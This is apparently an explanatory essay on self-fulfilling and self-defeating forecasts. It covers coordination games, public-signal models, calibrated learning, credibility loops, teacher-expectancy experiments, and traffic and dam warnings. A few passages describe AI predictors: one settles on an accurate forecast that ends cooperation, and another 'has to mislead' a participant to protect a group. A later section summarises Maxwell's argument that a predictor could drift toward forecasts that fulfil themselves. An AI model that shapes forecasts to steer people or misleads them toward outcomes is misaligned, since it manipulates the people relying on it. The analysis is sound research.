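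These figures assume that hearers know how many others heard the forecast. Suppose a forecaster reaches 90% of the group but her listeners think she reaches 70%. They expect at most 70% to hunt stag, so they hunt hare, and a forecast that could have come true fails. If she reaches 70% but her listeners think she reaches 90%, and they fully trust her, they hunt stag, get 2.8 each, and learn that her forecast was 20 points too high.

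A forecast can come true without describing an equilibrium if some people don't see it. When r = 0.8 and the forecast comes true, the 20% who hunted hare got 3 but could have got 3.2 by hunting stag. If the group learns the result and hunts again, the hare hunters have reason to switch, and everyone may end up hunting stag.

Breaking up a successful hunt takes much less influence. Suppose people expect 90% to hunt stag, so without a forecast everyone does. A forecaster who reaches the whole group and predicts that nobody will hunt stag needs a credibility of only about 0.17 to be right. If she reaches 30% of the group, she can predict that 70% will hunt stag and be right with a credibility just above 0.75. The people who missed her forecast still hunt stag, and they get less than they would have from hunting hares.

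### Why it matters that others heard it too

In Diamond's example, a newspaper reports that a bank is doing badly. Even depositors who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it and act on it. He thinks an unexpected run requires news that nearly all depositors see and believe others see. The same story sent to each depositor in a private letter might have much less effect, because no recipient would know about the other letters.

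*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) measured this extra effect in a model of people who want both to be right about some quantity and to be close to what others do. The weight they put on matching others is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Each person sees a public signal, which everyone knows everyone has seen, and her own private signal. Both contain random error. A signal's *precision* is one over the variance of its error. The public signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β.

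If people cared only about being right, they would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium they give it a weight of

α/(α + β(1 − λ)).

If both precisions are 1, the weight is 0.5 when λ = 0, 0.67 when λ = 0.5 and 0.83 when λ = 0.8. Each person still thinks the two signals are equally informative as λ rises, so the higher weight doesn't mean people have become more gullible.

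The extra weight on the public signal comes from what people expect of each other. If the public signal and my private one are equally precise, my best estimate of the quantity is halfway between them. I can't see your private signal, so that estimate is also my best guess at it. You will average your signal with the public one too, so I expect your estimate to lie three quarters of the way from my private signal to the public one. My guess about your guess about other people's estimates lies seven eighths of the way there, and so on. The more I care about matching others, the more these later guesses count.

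When people gain by acting alike, a public forecast that deserves half the weight as evidence can get five sixths of the weight in their actions. If the forecast is for 100 visitors and my private evidence points to zero, I would estimate 50 but act as if I expected 83. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found that people also give public information extra weight in a wider class of economic models of this kind. When people want to avoid each other, they give the public forecast less weight than it deserves as evidence.

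Morris and Shin mention Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach large audiences, and that the goods advertised this way tend to be ones people value partly because others have them. The advertisers seem to be paying for each viewer to know that many others are watching.

The extra weight people put on a public forecast doesn't by itself give the forecaster a choice of outcomes. Morris and Shin's model has only one equilibrium whatever the values of α, β and λ. They report that in games with two actions, such as attacking a currency or not, the number of equilibria depends on how precise public information is relative to private information. If everyone knew the true state of the economy, an attack and no attack could both be equilibria. If people have fairly precise private signals and public information is poor by comparison, there is only one equilibrium. A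 highly precise public forecast can make more than one possible again. So a forecaster who knew far more than her audience could have several accurate forecasts to choose from, while a mediocre forecaster with the same number of readers in the same market would have only one.

*Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2006) changes Morris and Shin's model so that only some people receive the public signal. If a share r receive it, they give it a weight of α/(α + β(1 − λr)), where α and β are the precisions of the public and private signals and λ is the strength of the motive to coordinate. With both precisions at 1 and λ = 0.8, the weight is 0.83 when everyone receives the signal, 0.63 when half do and 0.52 when a tenth do. Averaged over the whole population, including people who don't receive the signal, the weight falls from 0.83 at full reach to 0.31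 at half reach. Halving the audience cuts the forecast's influence by more than half because the remaining listeners also have less reason to follow it.

Any error in the signal gets the extra weight as well. Morris and Shin showed that more precise public information can then leave people's actions further from the truth on average, and Cornand and Heinemann concluded that a central bank with an imprecise forecast should sometimes tell only part of the public. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that the first result requires public information to be much worse than private information. In Morris and Shin's formula, private signals have to be at least eight times as precise as the public one. An excellent forecaster is very unlikely to be in that position. (Telling only part of the public can be best in a wider range of cases, but never when the public signal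 is at least twice as precise as the private ones.)

Credit ratings may work as a public signal of this kind. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006), in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, modelled a firm that chooses between a safe project and a risky one after investors have set its borrowing cost. If investors expect the safe project, they lend cheaply and the firm has reason to choose it. If they expect the risky one, they charge more, and the higher cost pushes the firm towards the risky project, so either expectation can confirm itself. When enough investors act on the agency's rating, the others do better by acting on it too, and the rating determines which outcome occurs. The agency doesn't need to know more than the investors, but they do need to watch the same rating. The model shows how ratings could select an outcome, but not how often they have.

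### Outcomes that no forecast can select

Even a trusted forecaster can't get people to choose a *dominated* action, one that is worse for them than some alternative whatever everyone else does. If the stag hunters could also hunt mice, which always pay 1, a forecast that the group will hunt mice could not come true, because anyone who believed it would hunt hares instead. Similarly, if each person gains more by keeping her money no matter how many others give, a forecast that everyone will donate to a project would fail even if everyone believed it.

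When everyone hears and fully believes a forecast of what each person will do, the forecast can be accurate only if it describes a Nash equilibrium (the equilibrium defined above). Under any other forecast, at least one person would do better by departing from her predicted action.

A forecaster can bring about more outcomes by telling different people different things. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge and each can slow down or keep going. If both slow down, they squeeze past each other and get 6 each. If only one slows down, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, they crash and get 0. The forecaster picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both slow down, only the first does, or only the second does. She privately tells a driver who is meant to keep going that the other will certainly slow down. She tells a driver who is meant to slow down that there's a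 50% chance the other will.

A driver who hears 50% expects 4 from slowing down and 3.5 from keeping going, so she slows down. A driver who hears that the other will certainly slow down expects 6 from slowing down and 7 from keeping going, so she keeps going. The forecasts are right over many crossings, so when the forecaster says 50%, the other driver slows down half the time. The drivers get 5 each on average. A forecast that both drivers could see would get them at most 4.67 on average, which they'd get if each slowed down at random two thirds of the time.

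In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only her own action, and no player gains by ignoring what she hears. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that players can reach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator. They play the game repeatedly, and each forecasts what the others will do and picks her best action given that forecast. If the forecasts are *calibrated*, so that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, the long-run pattern of play approaches that set.

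In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Sham Kakade and Dean Foster studied the case where everyone uses one public forecast. The long-run pattern of play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, and in most rounds the forecast is close to some Nash equilibrium. A service that gives everybody the same forecast is therefore more restricted than one that answers each person separately. Neither theorem determines which equilibrium people will reach, so where several exist, a calibrated forecaster could end up at a good one or a bad one.

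### An accurate predictor that ends cooperation

In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) studied which equilibrium an accuracy-seeking predictor reaches. In their game, each person in a group has some money and can pay part of it to help prevent a disaster. If too few people pay, everyone risks losing their money. A person gains from paying only if the group is exactly one contributor short. If it is short by more than one, her payment can't save the group, and if it already has enough, she is safe without paying.

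If everyone fully trusts the predictor, a forecast of who will pay is accurate exactly when it describes an equilibrium that leaves nobody indifferent. Suppose at least 50 of 100 people must pay to prevent a disaster. The forecast that nobody will pay is perfectly accurate, and so is any forecast that names exactly 50 payers, but only the second kind prevents the disaster.

The predictor starts with a forecast, then each round announces the previous round's result. If it first names 50 payers, those 50 pay and the forecast stays right in every later round. If it names 49, each of the 51 others thinks she is the missing contributor and pays, while the 49 decide their payment would be wasted. The predictor then announces the 51 who paid, everyone concludes that her own payment isn't needed, and nobody pays from then on. If it first names any other number, nobody pays in any round. Of the 101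 possible starting totals from 0 to 100, only 50 leads to a safe group.

Góis and colleagues proved the general version, in which the predictor settles within two steps. As the group grows, the chance that it settles on nobody paying approaches 1, because a random starting point almost never has the right number of payers. The result depends on people reacting all at once and very sharply, and on a forecast that names each payer. With the same 100 people, a predictor that understood the game could immediately announce a group of 50 payers and be just as accurate.

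Sometimes no accurate forecast prevents the disaster. Góis and colleagues arranged three people in a row, where each person's group is herself and her immediate neighbours, and a group is safe only if at least two thirds of its members pay. The people at the ends are each in a group of two, so all three people must pay to keep both of those groups safe. But the middle person's own group of three is safe once her two neighbours pay, so she would rather not. The only accurate forecast is that nobody will pay.

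Trust can also vary. After each round, every person compares how well the predictor's forecast and her own earlier expectation matched what her neighbours did, and adjusts her trust accordingly. In the row of three, a predictor that aims for accuracy announces that nobody will pay, is right every time, and gains almost complete trust. A predictor that aims to protect the group has to mislead the person in the middle. Her trust falls with each misleading forecast, and eventually the predictor has to rebuild that trust before it can mislead her again.

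The simulations used a network of 20 people over 20 rounds, each starting with a trust of 0.5. When the required share of contributors was 20% or 30%, predictors trained for accuracy did reasonably well. At higher requirements, they led to very little cooperation. Predictors trained to protect the group did better on that measure and worse on accuracy. Their training used the exact rule by which the simulated people made decisions, a large advantage that real forecasters lack.

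### Announcements in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible Assignments in Coordination Games*, tested whether players in small coordination games follow an outsider who recommends an equilibrium, when they are free to ignore the recommendation. When the equilibria were equally good, players mostly followed it. When another equilibrium paid both players more than the recommended one, many stopped following it. The recommended action was still best for anyone who expected her partner to follow the recommendation, but players apparently doubted that their partner would. So a forecast's credibility can depend on which outcome it names, and the models above leave out this dependence.

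A signal can coordinate people even if it contains no information. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets in which the price could settle at a high or a low level, because buyers' values and sellers' costs depended on the final price. Before trading, the experimenters announced a forecast that everyone knew had been chosen at random. Economists call such an irrelevant public signal a *sunspot*. In markets that matched all orders at a single moment, traders coordinated on the announcement, so prices were high after one forecast and low after the other.

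For an announcement to work, traders had to share an understanding of what it meant for prices. Messages about a high or low forecast worked better than messages about sunshine and rain, because either kind of weather could stand for high prices. Announcements also mattered less in markets where traders could watch each other's offers as they came in, because they could see where the price was heading and had less need of a signal. A forecaster might likewise have less power to select an outcome when people can watch each other's choices as they are made.

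Other experiments suggest that people react less to whether a signal is public than the theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann cite coordination experiments by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) and by Cornand (2005) that found only small differences between the effects of public and private information. They also discuss an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker (2003) in which most people responded sensibly to information and expected others to do the same, but rarely considered what others would think about others.

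If people stop reasoning early, the public signal loses some but not all of its extra weight. In the example with equal precisions and λ = 0.8, a person who assumes that everyone else follows their own best estimate gives the public signal a weight of 0.70. One more step of reasoning raises it to 0.78, close to the equilibrium weight of 0.83. The small differences in the experiments suggest that many people don't complete even the first step, at least among strangers in a laboratory facing an unfamiliar game.

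### A forecast that became an industry's plan

Moore's law was Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how it became a shared industry roadmap. The American Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and firms, investors and governments could then plan research and investment around the same dates. Moore said in 1996 that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once established, because everyone in the industry knows that a firm that leaves the curve will fall behind.

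The roadmap resembles the forecast in the stag hunt. A company that makes chip-production machines must start developing them years before anyone can buy them, and it loses money if chip makers aren't ready. Chip makers need the machines to exist. When each company expects the others to plan for the same date, investing is safer for all of them, and the resulting pace seems to confirm the forecast.

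Chip makers had strong reasons to improve their products even without a forecast, so it's hard to know how much of the pace came from the shared expectation. A slower forecast might also have come true if the whole industry had planned around it. A much faster one would have failed once engineers could no longer keep up, no matter how many firms believed it.

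## How a forecaster gains and loses credibility

In the models so far, credibility is a fixed number. In practice, people revise it as they see how forecasts turn out, and a forecaster with enough influence can affect those outcomes.

### The credibility loop

The sociologist Richard Henshel studied how a forecaster's credibility and accuracy reinforce each other. A good record earns a forecaster trust, trust gives her influence, and influence makes her later forecasts come true, which improves her record. In *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops*, Aligica (2009) calls this "prestige loop" the key concept in Henshel's work.

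Henshel applied the idea to election polls. When a poll puts a candidate ahead, donors give her more money, volunteers join her and prominent people endorse her because she looks likely to win. Her stronger campaign then wins votes, even if the poll didn't change any voter's mind directly. The pollster looks accurate, so donors take his next poll more seriously.

The loop raises a forecaster's credibility only if people move towards the forecast. If they move away from it, as drivers do in the traffic example, a forecaster with more influence is wrong more often and loses trust. Henshel (1993) argued in *Do self-fulfilling prophecies improve or degrade predictive accuracy?* that sociology and economics could answer the title's question differently and both be right.

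A series of banks like the one in Diamond's example shows how quickly the loop can accelerate. At that bank, a forecaster needed an rc of about 0.42 to start a run with an accurate forecast and about 0.58 to stop one. Suppose that without a forecast, depositors would be calm at half of the banks and panicking at the other half. The forecaster reaches 90% of depositors and predicts whether there will be a run at each bank in turn. She is either skilled, and right 90% of the time, or a guesser who is right half the time. Depositors initially think there's a 10% chance that she is skilled, and her credibility c is always their current estimate of that chance.

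| Hits in a row | Credibility c | rc | What her forecasts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.35 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | Start a run |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Start or stop a run |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Start or stop a run |

A forecaster who is only guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting her first four forecasts right. If she does, she can then start a run by predicting one, so her forecasts about calm banks always come true and her chance of a fifth hit rises to 3 in 4. About one guesser in 21 gets all five right. After that, every forecast such a guesser makes comes true, and by the tenth, depositors are 98% sure that she's skilled.

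A miss reverses this loop when the forecaster's credibility is only just high enough to move people. A guesser is five times as likely to miss as a skilled forecaster, so one miss cancels nearly three hits. Suppose she has five hits and predicts a bank run, but the government announces deposit insurance the same day and the run never happens. Her credibility drops from 0.68 to 0.30, and she can no longer start or stop anything. After ten hits, the same miss would lower her credibility only to 0.89, and she would keep both powers.

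Charles Ponzi's investment scheme of 1920 grew through a similar loop. He promised investors a 50% return in 45 days from trading postal coupons, a trade he never attempted, and paid the early ones with later investors' money. According to Biggs, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the first 17 investors put in about $100 each, received their returns and told their friends. New investment then quadrupled each month until July, when about 20,000 people invested. Ponzi stopped taking deposits when the authorities investigated him, but most investors still left their money in. The scheme collapsed some weeks later, when a newspaper discovered that he had once been arrested for fraud.

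### Why a run of hits can mislead

The depositors in the bank example used Bayes' rule. A skilled forecaster gets five hits in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a guesser with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Multiplying these by the starting chances that the forecaster is skilled (10%) or guessing (90%) gives 0.059 and 0.028, so the chance that the forecaster is skilled is now 0.059/(0.059 + 0.028), or about 68%.

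That answer is right if nobody acts on her forecasts. But if people's belief would have made all five forecasts come true whoever made them, a guesser and a skilled forecaster were equally certain to get five hits. The hits are then no evidence of skill, and the chance that she is skilled should stay at 10%.

Most records will fall between these cases. Suppose a forecaster's predictions fulfil themselves on half of the questions and she can't affect the other half. A skilled forecaster then gets a hit 95% of the time and a guesser 75% of the time, so five hits raise the chance that she's skilled from 10% to only 27%. A listener who allows for her influence should therefore give her less credit for hits but count misses against her as much as ever, because misses can happen only on questions she can't affect, where a guesser is still five times as likely to miss as a skilled forecaster.

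The first four hits were real evidence of the forecaster's skill, because she couldn't yet affect the banks. The depositors' mistake therefore began with the fifth bank. A careful observer would be 54% sure of her skill after four hits, 60% sure after five, and still 60% sure after ten.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the places on the list, and they record more crime there, so the forecasts seem to work and she trusts them more. The other captain uses the list only to share out the difficult patrols fairly, without changing how many officers each place gets. She finds that the forecasts don't match the recorded crime, so she looks for the fault.

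The article calls the first captain's growing trust a "credibility feedback loop", as distinct from a loop in which the skewed crime figures go back into the software and change its later forecasts. It adds that people often rely on a prediction for reasons other than its record, for instance because others use it, the rules require it or they have nothing else. If the prediction then fulfils itself, the result seems to justify their reason for trusting it, even when that reason was a prejudice.

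A medical prediction model can seem to perform better because acting on it harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones used to survive for six months. If survival in the second group drops to 30%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 30, and the model seems to separate the groups better than before.

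In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, such harmful models appeared under ordinary assumptions about how well treatment works. After the hospital began using them, some models' scores for ranking patients rose by more than 0.1, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

An inaccurate forecast can be just as misleading as an accurate one. If a firm's forecast shows sales falling short of their target, managers may offer discounts, and the forecast then turns out too low because they acted on it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) gives this example, and notes that a central bank's inflation forecasts are similarly hard to judge because the bank uses them to set interest rates, which then change inflation.

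### Telling skill from influence

One way to test a forecaster's skill is to have her seal some of her forecasts until the outcome is known. If she gets five sealed forecasts right, the original calculation applies, and the chance that she's skilled is 68%. She must know in advance which forecasts will be sealed, because announcing a forecast can change the outcome. In the turnout model with r = c = 0.9, a forecast of 93% is accurate if she announces it, but if she seals it, turnout will be 50% and she will look badly wrong. For a sealed forecast, she should predict the 50% baseline.

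Medical researchers use a similar method to measure how much of a drug's effect comes from the patient's expectations. Biggs describes experiments in which all the patients on a drip receive a painkiller, but only some know it. Any extra relief in that group comes from knowing about the treatment. A forecaster's client could likewise choose at random which forecasts to publish and compare the outcomes.

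Comparing sealed and published forecasts shows whether publication changed the outcome. In medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes and so was not useful for their decisions. The comparison can't show whether other forecasts would also have come true. In the turnout model, a forecaster who predicts 50% is right whether she seals the forecast or announces it, but she would also have been right if she had announced 93%.

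Another test uses questions whose answers the forecaster can't affect, such as the weather or an event that has already happened but hasn't been reported. The forecasts don't have to be kept secret, but the test measures a different skill. A system that forecasts rainfall very well may be poor at predicting what depositors will do, so a good score on rain should only modestly raise trust in its predictions about banks.

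Both tests can be burdensome. A doctor who predicts that a patient in a coma will not recover, and then withdraws life support, never learns whether the prediction was wrong. To find out, she would have to keep treating some of the patients she expects to die. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* notes that people often have to act before anyone can run a controlled study, so they have only the misleading record to check.

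### How prior knowledge weakens a forecast

Experiments in schools give the best-known evidence on when people accept a forecast. In a 1968 study, Rosenthal and Jacobson tested the pupils of an elementary school and told teachers that the test identified children about to make rapid progress. They had actually picked those children, a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later the chosen children had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the others. Critics disputed the measurements, and attempts to repeat the experiment gave conflicting results.

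Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 such experiments and found that the effect depended on how long teachers had known the pupils before hearing the prediction. The effect size is the difference in average IQ between the chosen children and the rest, divided by the standard deviation of the rest.

| Weeks teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect size |
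|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.32 is about 5 points. The average effect over all 18 experiments was 0.11, and prior contact between teachers and pupils accounted for about half of the variation between experiments. In one experiment, where teachers had known their pupils for about 19 weeks, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement.

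The prediction's effect was almost gone by the second week, as if teachers who knew a child rejected it outright. If they had averaged the prediction with what they had seen, its effect would probably have shrunk gradually over the weeks. However, the shape of the drop is uncertain because each of the first three rows has only three or four experiments.

Raudenbush also cautions that researchers who kept prior contact short tended to make the prediction more convincing in other ways. One researcher falsified past grades and teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores, and in another experiment the principal met each teacher to stress how important the results were. The predictions were also baseless, so experienced teachers were right to ignore them. Those teachers might have been more willing to accept a surprising prediction that was true.

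Later reviewers have been cautious about the size of these effects. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* concludes that expectations do fulfil themselves, but that the effects are generally "small, fragile, and fleeting" and the claim about IQ is at best weakly established. Biggs reports some larger effects. Experiments with trainees in the Israeli army found an average effect of 0.86, and in data from Michigan schools, Black students' predicted grade rose from a C to a B+ between a teacher's lowest and highest expectations. But he reports that effects on pupils seem to fade in later years, and that teachers' expectations are usually accurate to begin with.

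Researchers found a similar limit in a music experiment. They secretly reversed a website's popularity ranking, so the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. Downloads of those songs rose and downloads of the best songs fell. But over time the very best songs climbed back up the ranking, because listeners could hear that they were good.

### The plausibility limit

The turnout model left out people's tendency to discount implausible forecasts. We can add it by setting c to 0.9 for any forecast within 30 points of what people already expect, and to 0.2 for anything further away. With b at 0.5 and r at 0.9, if the forecaster announces 93%, which was accurate when c was always 0.9, her listeners now expect only about 59%, and turnout is 68%, 25 points below her forecast.

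No other forecast above 50% is accurate either. If she announces 80%, the highest number people take seriously, turnout is 89%, which is above her forecast. If she announces 81%, she loses her credibility and turnout is only 64%. Between these two forecasts, the reaction function jumps from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. The same thing happens below 50%, so 50% is her only accurate forecast, and it is still unstable. If she announces 51% and then keeps correcting her forecast to the last turnout, her forecasts climb to about 88% and then cycle through 66%, 78% and 88% without ever being accurate.

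This forecaster can still move turnout by almost 40 points, but she can no longer choose between accurate forecasts. To regain that choice, she needs a credibility of about 0.54 for distant forecasts. At that level, forecasts of about 80% and 20% become accurate.

A better record lets a forecaster convince listeners of less likely outcomes, but even a superhuman record has limits. Suppose listeners think an outcome has a 1% chance, and a forecaster who is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions predicts it. By Bayes' rule, they should now give it a chance of about 8%. If she is right 99% of the time, they should give it 50%, and if she is right 99.9% of the time, 91%. But if they had thought the chance was one in a million, even a forecaster who is right 99.9% of the time should raise it to only about 0.1%.

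It takes a forecaster a long time to build a record that shows she is almost always right. If she has made n forecasts without a miss, a standard statistical rule lets us conclude only that her error rate is probably below 3/n. She would need about 3,000 forecasts without a miss to show that she is right at least 99.9% of the time. Self-fulfilling forecasts wouldn't count, and success on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of her accuracy on extraordinary ones.

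In a coordination game, however, people can act on a forecast they don't find convincing, just as Diamond's depositors might act on a newspaper story they know is wrong. So a forecaster with a famous record might get past the limit because everyone knows that everyone else trusts her.

### Reaching a distant outcome in steps

A forecaster might also try to reach an implausible outcome through a series of plausible forecasts. In the town that expected a turnout of 1%, a forecaster with r = c = 0.9 could accurately predict 68% or 83%, but the 30-point limit now puts both too far from 1% for people to believe. Suppose she announces roughly the highest turnout people will take seriously, and before each new march everybody expects the last turnout to repeat.

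| March | Turnout people expect | Her forecast | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 39% | 18% |
| 3 | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| 4 | 34% | 64% | 69% |
| 5 | 69% | 98% | 98% |

The forecaster gets almost the whole town to march, and her last forecast is exactly right. But her first three forecasts were 22, 21 and 14 points too high, and the turnout figures in the table depend on her credibility surviving these errors. If the first error had cut her credibility to 0.5, turnout would have fallen to 6% at the second march instead of rising.

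She can't avoid these misses by being honest. At each of the first three marches, the only accurate forecast within 30 points of what people expect is a turnout of about 1%. Her plan therefore depends on people remembering only that she predicted a rise and that more people came, since by that standard she has been right every time. If they compare her numbers with the turnout, she soon loses their trust.

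### When a machine believes in predictors

A machine's beliefs about predictors can also lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. In a 2019 forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell argued that building a system with no model of itself, so that it can't take its own influence into account, isn't enough to prevent them.

He imagines two predictors, A and B. A knows nothing about itself, but it has learned from past data that B's forecasts almost always come true. A also expects that an important person will soon ask B for a forecast and act on the answer. A makes its own predictions by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible.

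Given B's record, a draft in which B's forecast is wrong is implausible, so A changes the forecast to match the events in the story. But the important person would act differently on the new forecast, so A has to change the events too. The revisions stop when B's forecast in the story is accurate. A doesn't need to know that it is a predictor itself.

A would learn that B is always right even if B's past forecasts came true only because people acted on them. The accurate forecast A ends up with may depend on its first draft, just as the oracle's starting point mattered in the startup example.

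Maxwell was not sure this would happen. Changing the forecast to fit the events and changing the events to fit the forecast can undo each other, so neither change is certain to make the story more plausible. He still thought a good search would tend to find an accurate forecast, because stories with accurate forecasts would be among the most plausible. Even then, A's story comes true only if B gives the forecast that A wrote for it. This would be more likely if B were a copy of A, or if each system could see the other's forecasts.

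Repetition could have the same result if people keep asking a system the same question and it adjusts each answer to how they reacted to the last one.

Maxwell suggested asking the system what would happen if everybody ignored its prediction, which would remove the prediction's influence much as sealing a forecast does. The question would probably also have to assume that people ignore every other trusted predictor. Otherwise, predictor A could leave out the influence of its own prediction and still adjust that prediction to fit the influence of predictor B.

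## When more influence adds no accurate forecasts

The march, the bank run and the stag hunt all involve people who gain by doing what others do. Drivers gain by taking roads that others avoid, and more listeners or more trust would not give a traffic forecaster a second accurate forecast. This is the most serious objection to the claim that influence widens a forecaster's range of self-fulfilling outcomes, because many public forecasts are about things people want to avoid.

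### Two ways into town

Suppose drivers can enter a town by a bridge or a tunnel, and a forecaster announces the share p who will take the bridge. Each driver takes the bridge unless she expects it to be busier than she can stand. Let H(x) now be the share of drivers whose limit lies below x, with the same S-shaped curve as in the march. If everybody expects a share x on the bridge, a share 1 − H(x) takes it. Without a forecast, everybody expects half (b = 0.5), and half of them go that way. With a forecast, the share on the bridge is

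f(p) = (1 − r)·(1 − H(b)) + r·(1 − H(cp + (1 − c)b)).

This is the turnout formula with the reaction reversed. Let r and c both be 0.9. If the forecaster announces 60%, only 31% take the bridge. If she corrects her forecast to 31%, drivers expect light traffic and 81% take it. If she then announces 81%, 10% take it, and if she announces 10%, 93% do. After that, her forecasts swing between about 7% and 93%, and each one is wrong by 86 points. At the march, the same forecaster could have announced either 7% or 93% and been right.

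Here only the 50% forecast is accurate, and it would still be the only accurate one if everybody heard and believed her. A higher forecast leads fewer drivers to take the bridge, so if one forecast is exactly right, any higher one must be too high.

More influence also makes the accurate forecast harder to find. An amateur whom nobody follows is 3 points off if he announces 53%. If the influential forecaster announces 53%, she is 9 points off, because her forecast pushes drivers away from the bridge and only about 44% take it. To come within 5 points of the actual share, he can announce anything from 45% to 55%, while she has to stay between about 48.4% and 51.6%.

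Repeated correction still works if rc is below 0.4. A forecaster with r = 0.6 and c = 0.5 who starts at 60% would next forecast 43%, 55%, 46% and 53%, approaching 50%. Above 0.4, she needs to make smaller corrections. If the forecaster with r = c = 0.9 moves only a third of the way from her forecast of 60% towards the result of 31%, her next forecast is 50.3%. If she moves more than about two thirds of the way each time, the swings never die out. Rush hour comes every day, so a traffic service could find out by experiment how far to move.

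A client who checked only averages would miss the swings, because the forecasts and the share on the bridge both average 50%.

The objection has a limit. Imagine ten drivers who each want the emptier of two identical roads and completely trust a forecast of who will take which road. Any of the 252 lists that put five drivers on each road would be accurate, because a driver who switched would end up on a road with six cars. If nobody heard the forecast, only the list that matched what the drivers did anyway would be accurate. Influence therefore adds 251 accurate forecasts of who goes where, though all of them put five cars on each road. This could matter if one road were slower or more dangerous and the same people kept getting it.

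### When the answer has to be yes or no

Suppose 60% of drivers normally take a bridge, which counts as busy when more than half of them do. A forecaster with no followers can predict "busy" and be right. If she gains enough followers to shift 10% of all drivers, predicting "busy" becomes wrong because only half of drivers then take the bridge. Predicting "quiet" is also wrong because it draws more than the usual 60%. Her added influence has reduced the number of accurate forecasts from one to none.

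Letting her announce a percentage restores the accurate forecast only if drivers react smoothly to it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) collects reasons why people often don't. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. Voters treat a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%. Shoppers react much more to a rise from $39.99 to $40 than to other one-cent rises.

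The reasons about voters matter little in a large crowd. If the bridge forecaster had to round to whole percentages, her forecast would be within half a point of the accurate one, and her result would be off by at most about 1.5 points. Large jumps matter more and can leave her with no accurate forecast, as in the example of accident precautions.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells Nineveh that it will be destroyed in forty days. The people repent, and God spares the city. If people believe a warning and act on it, they can prevent what it predicted, and the warning can then look false.

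For example, an engineer warns a town that its dam may fail. The higher the probability she announces, the more the town spends on repairs, so announcing a probability p makes the real probability 0.8 − 0.7p. If she announces 80%, the probability without repairs, the real probability falls to 24%. Her only accurate forecast is 47%. It would be 59% if the town gave her forecast half as much weight, and 80% if the town ignored her, so more trust lowers the accurate forecast but doesn't add a second one.

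The accurate warning is also not the most useful one, because it leaves the dam with a 47% chance of failing, while announcing a 100% chance would cut the risk to 10%. But if she gave that warning to a hundred similar towns, about ten dams would fail instead of the hundred she predicted, and the towns might stop listening.

She could avoid the problem by making two conditional forecasts, an 80% chance of failure if the town does nothing and a 10% chance if it makes every repair. Both can be right whatever the town decides. But a town that repairs its dam never learns whether the 80% was right, so somebody would have to check that figure against how often similar unrepaired dams fail.

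Harel's real-world example is the snow leopard. Decades ago, many scientists expected it to go extinct soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the endangered list. Harel considers this a clear case of a self-defeating prediction, but a species can also leave such a list because biologists have counted it more accurately.

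### Reactions that nobody can foresee, and people who want the forecast to fail

Harel calls a reaction *weak* if a scientist could predict it and nobody is trying to make the forecast false. In his main example, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a low price. Growers who believe the forecast plant something else, the glut never comes, and the price may even rise. An accurate public forecast may still exist here, and Harel thinks researchers have to check case by case whether one does.

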